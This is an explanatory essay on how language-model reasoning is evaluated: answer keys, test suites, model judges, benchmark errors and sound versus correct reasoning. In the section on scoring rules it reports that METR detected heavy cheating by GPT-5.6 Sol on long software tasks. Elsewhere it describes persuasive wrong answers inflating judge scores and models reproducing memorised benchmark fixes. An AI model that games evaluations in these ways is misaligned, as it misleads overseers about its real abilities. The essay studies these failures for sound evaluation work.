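# Evaluating language model reasoning: checkable answers and judgements of plausibility

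## What separates checking an answer from judging whether it is plausible?

People often ask language models for reasoning, such as worked mathematics, computer code, medical advice or arguments about policy. If there is something that can settle whether the output is right, such as an answer key or a set of tests, people check the output against it. Otherwise, a person or a second model reads the output and judges whether it seems right.

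Suppose someone sends a model two requests. In the first, they ask for the value of an integral. In the second, they present an argument that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre and ask whether it is convincing.

Suppose we ask a model to integrate the product of sin(x)/x, sin(x/3)/(x/3), sin(x/5)/(x/5) and so on up to sin(x/15)/(x/15), from zero to infinity. The integral of sin(x)/x alone is π/2, and it stays at π/2 as we add each factor up to sin(x/13)/(x/13). If the model replies "π/2", it gives the answer most readers would expect, but that answer is wrong. David and Jonathan Borwein, who described these integrals in 2001, showed that the pattern holds only while the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … stays below 1. Adding 1/15 takes the sum from about 0.955 to about 1.022, and the integral drops below π/2 by roughly 0.00000000002. The difference does not show up in a numerical calculation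 to ten decimal places, but it does in one to twelve.

Now suppose the model's answer is that the argument for the driving charge is convincing. A reader could show that parts of this answer are wrong if, for example, the argument relies on a traffic figure that the city's own records contradict, or its conclusion that pollution will fall rests on a premise about travel times alone. But after dealing with all such errors, the reader must still judge whether the benefits outweigh the burden on people who cannot avoid driving. Two competent economists with the same records may disagree about this, and no calculation will show that one of them is mistaken.

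The integral, unlike the driving charge, has a *ground truth*, a fact about whether an output is right that does not depend on how the output looks to whoever assesses it. A *reference answer* is an answer that people have accepted as correct and supplied to the grader. For the integral, it is π times a fraction with thirty digits in both the numerator and the denominator. A reference answer can be wrong. If the person who wrote the answer key had assumed the pattern continued, the key would give π/2, but the ground truth would be the same.

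A *verifier* is a procedure that compares an output with ground truth, in practice using a reference answer, a test suite or the rules of a proof system. A *judge* is a person or model that rates an output by reading it. Some judges also see a reference answer, and one that doesn't is called a "judge without a reference". Researchers use these terms loosely. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers train reasoning models, uses "verifier" for both programs that match answers and language models that grade by reading, so a grading system's label doesn't reliably show whether it compares the output with anything.

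An output is *correct* when its final answer or result is right. Its reasoning is *sound* when each step follows from what precedes it, so that the reasoning supports the answer. Logicians usually also require true premises. If a model argues that "every shorter product gave π/2, so this one does too", its reasoning is unsound even for the product ending in x/13, where the answer is right. The same argument gives the wrong answer for the product ending in x/15.

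*Plausibility* is how likely an output seems to be right to someone who has not checked it. The word was already used in research on how models explain their own predictions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguishes this from how accurately the explanation reflects the process behind the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the prediction was correct. Answers can also be convincing whether or not they are correct. For example, a reader can find "π/2" convincing as the value of an integral that no one has computed.

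### The range of tasks

Most tasks fall between the integral and the driving charge. The easiest tasks to check have one answer and few ways to write it. For the integral, a program extracts the final expression and tests whether it equals the reference answer, counting equivalent forms as the same.

Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many programs, with different variable names or different algorithms, satisfy one specification. A checker therefore runs the code and tests its behaviour rather than its text. If the task is to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, a test suite calls the function on chosen pairs of dates and compares the results with known counts.

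A formal proof checker inspects the reasoning itself. For example, a model might use Lean, a programming language for mathematics, to write a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The checker will accept the proof only if every step obeys Lean's rules.

A reply to someone who writes that their chest hurts has no answer key of this kind. Physicians can still write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, such as urging emergency care, asking how long the pain has lasted, and not suggesting waiting until morning. Somebody then has to read the reply and decide whether it meets each criterion. A forecast that a central bank will cut interest rates by next June has an exact answer, but nobody will know it until June. Experts who accept every figure in the argument about the driving charge may still disagree about the conclusion.

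*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for models, offers a practical way to find where a task falls. Suppose two experts each write a checking program from the task description without consulting each other. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. The integral meets this condition, and so does the working-days function once the description states which public holidays count. For the driving charge, the two programs would reflect different priorities. The guide tells task writers to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. That is reasonable advice for building a benchmark, but it doesn't help people who want to use a model for such requests.

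Yang and colleagues classify tasks by how an answer can be checked. A simple program can check a short numerical answer but not a proof in ordinary prose, although both are mathematics. They also describe a middle group of "semi-verifiable" tasks, in which a program can check part of the output or compare it loosely with a reference. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) divides tasks by subject, with mathematics, software engineering and formal reasoning on the checkable side and complex applications in healthcare and business on the other. Yang and colleagues' division fits the examples better. A hospital's question about the correct dose for a given body weight is as checkable as any sum, and the driving charge example contains a traffic figure that someone can look up.

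### Why ground truth may be missing

Majumdar defines more formally what it means for a task to have a determinate answer. Let X be the request and Y the target output. H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is the task's "reliability ceiling", which equals 1 when the request fixes the output completely. The shortfall, 1 − R*, consists of a resolvable part, which further information would close, and a subjective part, for which the missing information has no fixed value that anyone could supply.

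Majumdar calls arithmetic, formal proof and fully specified code "fully verifiable", since they have no shortfall of either kind. Medical diagnosis is "ideally verifiable" because, although the symptoms in the request may fit several diseases, more tests would in principle show which is correct. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable".

This classification depends on whether a question has a fixed answer, but an assessor also needs to know that answer. For example, the definition of π determines its decimal digit at position 10^30, but nobody has computed that digit, so nobody can grade a model's reply of "7". It therefore helps an assessor to sort cases by what prevents the answer from being checked.

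Sometimes an answer can be checked, but checking it is expensive. A laboratory assay will show whether a compound that a model proposed binds to its target protein, and a lawyer can establish in a week whether a long memorandum misstates the precedents. Reference answers reduce the expense only partly. Yang and colleagues note that scoring is automatic once a reference exists, but that every new task needs a new reference, and each one is expensive in expert fields. A common compromise is to pay for ground truth on only a sample of outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of outputs labelled by both human experts and a model judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The small set makes it possible to estimate how often the judge is wrong on the large one.

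The result of next year's election can't be checked yet, however much an evaluator spends. For such questions, Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. Their example is a model that gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If the model paid $0.60 for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win, the seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The forecasts must therefore be faulty, and we can know this before any votes are counted. Passing the test doesn't show that forecasts are accurate, because a model that gives 90% to the eventual loser and 10% to the winner also passes.

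Some questions have no agreed standard for a correct answer, and spending more time or money on them doesn't help. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) discuss a rater who has to say whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, recognising an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, recognising a slur from the Second World War. The instruction is ambiguous, and both answers are right under a reasonable reading. Other instructions are vague, meaning that it is clear how to read them but not where to draw the line. Guerdan and colleagues propose counting a reply as correct if it matches any reasonable answer. An answer key with a single entry would mark some reasonable replies as errors and so understate how well the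 model did.

Disagreement between raters alone does not prove that a standard is lacking. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and forms that make raters choose one answer when two seem reasonable. Imposing a standard does not always help either. As the 2024 paper points out, a rule that a comment is derogatory if and only if it contains a word from a fixed list gives every comment a definite answer, but the answers are of little use if the list is bad.

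The driving charge has all of these difficulties. A trial would be expensive, its effects on traffic and shops would take years to appear, and people would still disagree about how much weight to give those effects.

### From accuracy to pass rate

Whoever does the grading, an evaluation usually reports the share of outputs the grader accepted. How that share relates to the share that were correct depends on how often the grader accepts incorrect outputs and how often it rejects correct ones.

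Let *a* be the system's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let *T* be the grader's true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and *F* its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Accepted answers are either correct answers that passed, which make up *aT* of the total, or wrong answers that passed, which make up (1 − *a*)*F*. The pass rate *p* is their sum:

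p = aT + (1 − a)F

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using medical terms in which *T* is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − *F* is its specificity. A perfect verifier has *T* = 1 and *F* = 0, so its pass rate equals the accuracy. A judge that accepts every answer has *T* = *F* = 1 and gives every system a pass rate of 100%.

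A judge with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.5 accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. It accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of answers from a system that is 60% accurate, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% from one that is 80% accurate. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in acceptance rate.

Rewriting the formula as p = F + a(T − F) shows why. The difference *T* − *F* is the grader's *discrimination*, and it multiplies every gap in accuracy. Here it is 0.4, so a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in pass rate. If discrimination is zero, the pass rate does not depend on accuracy. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J, and Fiedler (2026) uses it as the main summary of a judge's quality in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

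The comparison so far has used the same *F* for both systems, but a judge decides by reading, and some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Suppose the weaker system writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 90% of its wrong answers. It then passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 90% of the time and overtakes the stronger system. The two would tie if *F* were 0.7 for the weaker system.

The share of accepted answers that are correct is *aT*/*p*, which is often the more useful number for someone who plans to act on accepted answers.

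| System | Accuracy | T | F | Pass rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 74% | 73% |
| Stronger | 80% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 88% |
| Weaker, more persuasive | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 60% |

The judge does not help in the last row, because 60% of all the answers are correct and 60% of those it accepted are correct. Yet this row has the highest score. A verifier can also have a high *F*, for instance when a test suite leaves out the difficult cases, but more fluent prose around the code will not raise *F*.

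Anyone who knows *T* and *F* can solve the formula for accuracy, a = (p − F)/(T − F). For the first two rows this recovers 60% and 80% exactly. If an evaluator measured *F* = 0.5 on the stronger system and then applied it to the persuasive one, the estimated accuracy would be (0.9 − 0.5)/0.4, or 100%, for a system that is right 60% of the time. Fiedler describes this danger in reusing one set of error rates across systems. Dividing by *T* − *F* also magnifies errors in the pass rate, especially when discrimination is low. At a discrimination of 0.4, an error of 4 points in the pass rate becomes 10 points in the accuracy, and at 0.1 it becomes 40.

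Papers differ in what they call a positive. Shen and colleagues count a failure as a positive, so their true-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge catches, or 1 − *F* in the notation above, and their false-positive rate is 1 − *T*. The discrimination is the same under either definition.

The formula assumes that each answer is either correct or incorrect. Even when ground truth is expensive to obtain or arrives late, *a* has a value that somebody could learn, but when no standard exists, somebody must choose one before *a* has a value. Lee and colleagues choose one by treating human assessment as the truth and assuming that raters either agree or have a set procedure for settling disagreements. Under that assumption, "80% accurate" means that the procedure would approve 80% of the answers.

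## How far can an answer key or a test suite be trusted?

Programs that grade mathematics and code sometimes reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. The people who write answer keys and tests also make mistakes. In 2026, two organisations found faults in a large share of the tasks in well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

### Matching an answer to a key

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a particle that starts at rest at (10, 0) and accelerates at 6 units along the x-axis and 4 along the y-axis. The question asks for the equation of its path, and the reference answer is y = (2/3)x − 20/3. A model worked through the problem at length and answered x = (3/2)y + 10.

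A grading program first has to find the model's final answer in the text. Developers usually tell the model to put that answer in a box, using a typesetting command that the program can search for, and the program takes whatever the box contains. This can go wrong when an answer has several parts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows a problem whose answer is ten whole numbers, from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14. The model found all ten but put five in each of two boxes, and two of the three grading programs compared rejected its answer.

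Next, the program normalises the answer by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces, and translating the typesetting for fractions and roots into expressions that algebra software can handle. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference, for instance by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the difference simplifies to zero. For the particle, the program has to rearrange one equation into the other. A program that only compares characters would reject the model's answer, although both equations describe the same line.

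*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a program rejected in this way. One question asks how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon cross inside it. The key uses the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In the other example, the key gives an angle as π/4 and the model wrote 45°. Accepting 45° requires knowing that the question is about an angle, but many grading programs are given only the two answers.

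Programs can also accept wrong answers. Many compare expressions by evaluating them as decimals and must allow for rounding. A program that treats two numbers as equal when they agree to ten decimal places would accept "π/2" for the integral of the product ending in x/15. A program that strips units during normalisation will accept "5 km" where the key has "5 m".

Huang and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of mathematics problems, gathered 8,000 answers from language models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. People who checked a sample of 1,000 labels nearly always agreed with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues report *recall*, another name for the true-positive rate *T*, and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

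Three widely used grading programs were tested on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that reasons at length. On four collections of questions, precision was about 0.99 or higher, but recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. On a further collection covering fields such as physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms, recall was between 0.35 and 0.58. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence that an answer matches the key, but a rejection is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Roughly one in six of the mathematics answers that the best-known program had not accepted was correct.

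Recall was also lower for the stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the hardest questions, and the programs often misjudge the answers to those questions. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a grading program accepts no wrong answers and has a recall of 0.98 for a weaker model and 0.92 for a stronger one. If the weaker model's true accuracy is 85% and the stronger model's is 90%, the weaker model would score 83.3% and the stronger one 82.8%.

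### Using a language model to do the matching

A language model can compare the answer with the reference instead. Researchers call a model used this way a model-based verifier. In the terms used above, it is a judge with a reference. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but because it decides by reading, its errors can be less predictable than a program's.

Huang and colleagues gave several such models the answers that a program had rejected. The best of them, a small model called general-verifier that its developers had trained for this task, had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 on these answers. This suggests grading with the program first and using the model only for the answers the program rejects. On the hardest of the four mathematics collections, adding general-verifier in this way raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

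*General-Reasoner* (2025), written by general-verifier's developers, reports a larger gain. On 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had judged correct, a rule-based program accepted 22.2% and general-verifier accepted 78.7%. The program did worst on lists and free text, and it also missed multiple-choice answers that wrote out the option instead of giving its letter. A verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100% on this sample, so the comparison can't show how often general-verifier accepts wrong answers.

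VerifyBench covers wrong answers as well. Li and colleagues collected 3,989 questions at the level of university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answer them. Two annotators labelled each answer and an independent reviewer checked the labels; 45% of the answers were correct. The researchers then tested verifiers under four conditions, showing each one either the full response or only the final answer, and letting it write either 8 tokens (short pieces of text) or about 4,000 before its verdict. They compared models trained for verification with general models but did not include a rule-based program.

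They report accuracy, meaning how often the verifier's verdict was right, and recall (*T*), the share of correct answers it accepted. A verdict is right when the verifier accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is *aT* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*), where *a* is the share of answers that are correct and *F* is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. We can set *a* = 0.45, solve for *F*, and then calculate precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table does this for four verifiers that saw the full response and could write at length. The last two columns are approximate because they assume that 45% of the answers behind each score are correct.

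| Verifier | Type | Accuracy | Recall (T) | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B-I | Trained to verify | 90% | 85% | 6% | 92% |
| general-verifier | Trained to verify | 79% | 93% | 32% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 91% | 94% | 11% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | General | 82% | 94% | 28% | 73% |

Three of the four models accept at least 93% of correct answers, but they differ widely in how many wrong answers they accept. Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are stricter and general models more inclusive, which fits xVerify but not general-verifier. Size is not a good guide either, as Qwen3-14B did better than the larger DeepSeek model.

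The result for general-verifier is the most worrying. It accepted only about 2% of wrong answers on the leftovers in the mathematics test, judging from its precision there, but about a third on VerifyBench. The VerifyBench questions cover more subjects, and Li and colleagues gave every verifier the instructions written for xVerify, which may have put general-verifier at a disadvantage. Even so, its error rates on one set of questions would have been a very poor guide to its error rates on the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, also cites a language model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, so its discrimination was only about 0.5.

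### Errors in the key

All these figures depend on the reference answer being correct. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how risky that assumption can be. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer as an object, often an integer. This avoids most problems with matching answers, because the grading program doesn't have to search through prose or interpret typesetting. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a researcher in the field several hours, and sometimes days, to solve.

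In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. The error rate was no higher in the hardest tier, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will be marked correct on only 1 − *e* of them. A model with accuracy *a* will score about a(1 − e), as long as it doesn't give the same wrong answers as the key. With 20% of the key wrong, systems that are 60% and 80% accurate would score 48% and 64%, which are too low but in the right order. This is roughly what happened with FrontierMath. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42%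 of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch's 42% is not a value for *e*, since an error in a problem need not make its reference answer wrong.

The order of models can change when one of them makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key. If the key gives π/2 for the integral that ends in x/15, a model that assumes the pattern continues will pass and one that works out the integral will fail. Wrong keys also matter more as systems improve. When a system solves nearly all of the problems, most of its remaining failures may come from errors in the key, and further gains on the benchmark would be hard to interpret.

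### Leaked problems and lucky guesses

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on some of the test problems, even if the key is right and the grading program makes no mistakes. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems that are new to it, and its training data included 10% of the test problems with their answers. If it has memorized all of those answers, it will score 10% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%. Every answer that passed is correct, so *T* and *F* can be perfect, but the score is higher than the model's accuracy on new problems, which is what a user normally cares about.

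The usual precaution is to keep the problems secret. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems that remain in FrontierMath. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of its problems.

Guessing raises scores most when there are few answers to choose from. A model that knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest will score 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the share of answers the model knew as (p − g)/(1 − g), where *p* is the score and *g* is the chance that a guess is right. Here that is 0.45/0.75, or 60%.

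The correction fails when guesses are better than random, as they usually are. Suppose a test has eight integrals from 0 to infinity, where the first integrand is sin(x)/x and each later one includes one more factor, up to sin(x/15)/(x/15). The test isn't multiple choice, but a model that answers "π/2" every time will score seven out of eight. A correct answer can thus rest on faulty reasoning, which an answer matcher can't detect because it checks only the final answer.

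### Tests that reject good code

A test suite checks only part of what a piece of code should do. A suite for the function that counts working days might try ten pairs of dates. If none of the pairs spans the end of February in a leap year, a function that handles leap years wrongly will pass. The suite will also fail a function that counts every day correctly if one test requires an error message that the task description never mentioned.

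The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, a set of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a bug report or request that the project's developers resolved with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests. Its own change, or *patch*, must pass the tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. These 500 tasks make up SWE-bench Verified.

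OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, one task for the project pylint is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not named in the description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

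In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task based on it describes only one of the faults, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the fault in the description and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one reason a model has trouble. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If they were all impossible and the other tasks were all sound, the best possible score would be 83.6%. The highest score at the time, 80.9%, would have been only 2.7 points below that.

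Some systems did pass tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and leaks help to explain this. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task text word for word in some cases. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score, but its findings show that leaks can help models pass narrow tests, because a model that has memorised the original solution can supply the details those tests require.

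OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew this advice later in 2026, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

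Some of the flaws raise scores. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the agents' review found only 531 tasks sound. At least 56 of the passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. In some of these, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. In others, the tests probably checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers named such incomplete tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

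### Tests that pass code nobody would merge

OpenAI's audits looked for faults in the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead examined patches written by models to see whether a project could *merge* them (add them to its code).

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and found that none were ready to merge without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. One of those four still failed to do what the task asked, and none of the four included adequate tests. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to get a passing patch ready to merge,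 compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took to do the whole task.

Four patches are too few to support a rate, and the reviewers were not the people who run these projects. A larger review by METR (2026) addressed both problems. It used four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They read 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by agents based on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know which patches came from a model and which from a person.

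The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers are therefore inconsistent, or have changed their standards since, and it would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that accepted human work doesn't meet. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests.

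METR treated every patch that failed the tests as if the maintainers would also have rejected it. The maintainers read 31 of these patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where SWE-bench Verified's narrow tests had rejected valid work. METR's results changed little when it corrected for this. OpenAI found many more faults of this kind because it searched among the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

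The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included failing to solve the problem, breaking other parts of the code, poor style and ignoring the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for its style may still be correct. The 24-point gap therefore combines errors by the tests with requirements that the tests were not meant to cover. The tests are a better guide to whether a patch works than the gap suggests, but the maintainers' decisions are closer to the right measure of how much work an agent will save a project.

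The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems with style. Its sample also ends with models from late 2025. But the gap could also be larger, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing patches in its earlier study.

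### Deciding what counts as a pass

Even with a fixed set of tests, evaluators have to decide which successes to count. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks used to estimate a model's *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs. METR has the model attempt over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

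METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly available model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this as roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about a day, so this figure extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested.

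A third option was to discard the attempts, which gave an estimate of 71 hours. But many of the attempts were on long tasks, and R&D World reports that discarding them left no data for several of those tasks. The confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated assumes something about what it would have done otherwise. Counting them as failures assumes that it would have failed all of those tasks, which is probably too harsh, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as on other tasks of similar length, but little data remained for the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

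## Does a correct final answer show that the reasoning was sound?

A guest checks into a hotel on 28 February 2024 and checks out on 3 March. How many nights does the guest pay for? Suppose a model reasons that February has 28 days, so the stay covers 28 February and 1, 2 and 3 March. That makes four dates, so the guest pays for four nights.

Four is the right answer, but the model made two mistakes. It didn't treat 2024 as a leap year, which lost the night of 29 February, and it counted the day of departure, which added a night. The first mistake alone would have given three, and the second alone five. An answer matcher would accept "4", but the same method gives four nights for the same dates in 2025, when the right answer is three, and five nights for a stay from 10 to 14 June, when the right answer is four.

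Errors that cancel this neatly are probably rare in long solutions. A model can also reach a right answer by guessing well. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, include a problem that asks for the largest constant C for which

√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) ≥ C

holds for all real numbers a, b and c. A model might try a = b = c = 1/2, find that the left side equals 3√2/2 (about 2.12), and give that as its answer because the three letters play the same role. The answer is right. But one trial shows only that C can't be larger than 3√2/2, and the model still has to show that no other values make the left side smaller. The published solution does this with Minkowski's inequality, a form of the triangle inequality. It shows that the left side is at least √(x² + (3−x)²), where x = a + b + c, and this is smallest when x =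 3/2. The shortcut of setting the letters equal fails on other problems. For positive numbers that add up to 3, the product abc is largest, not smallest, when they are equal.

### Grading the answer and the steps separately

Sheng and colleagues built the IneqMath benchmark to measure how often models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. It has 200 new test problems, written by medallists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 96 problems the model must find the best constant, and in the other 104 it must choose which relation, such as ≤ or ≥, holds between two expressions. One model judge compares the final answer with the reference. Four others each check the steps for one kind of flaw: generalising from a few examples, leaving out a necessary step, using rounded decimals where the argument needs exact values, or making arithmetic errors. A solution counts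 as fully correct only if it passes all five checks.

The researchers tested 29 models. On average, 43.0% of answers were right, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges. The table shows four of the models, the first from xAI and the rest from OpenAI.

| Model | Right answer | Passed all five judges | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
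| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Of these four, o3 has the lowest score for answers and the highest for complete solutions. A limit of 10,000 tokens per solution reduced its performance, and with higher limits its score for complete solutions levelled off at around 31%. Raising the limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens made no difference for o1.

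On average, the judges found missing steps in 85.0% of solutions, generalisation from examples in 59.7%, and arithmetic errors in only 6.8%. The models could calculate, but they often failed to give an argument. A missing step isn't necessarily a false one, though, and some of these solutions may have gaps that a mathematician could fill in a line.

The judges also make mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Suppose each of the four step judges wrongly rejected 10% of sound solutions, independently of the others. About 66% of sound solutions would then pass all four, so Grok 3 mini's 6% would mean about 9% of its solutions were sound, still far below 71.5%.

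In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human graders instead. They collected 146 problems with a definite answer from the IMO, the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, solved them. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then marked the reasoning, with access to the official solutions, and different annotators reviewed each label in three rounds.

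The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the graders found the reasoning sound in only 58 cases (39.7% of all solutions). On the IMO problems, 13 of 31 answers were right, and none of those 13 had sound reasoning. On the OpenMathReasoning problems, 57.7% of the right answers had sound reasoning. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 57.7% as the share of these right answers that had flawed solutions.

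All 58 sound solutions had right answers, so an answer key used to test soundness would have a true-positive rate of 1. But 59 of the 88 unsound solutions also had right answers, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.67. The key's discrimination on soundness, the difference between these rates, was therefore only 0.33, even if every answer was graded correctly.

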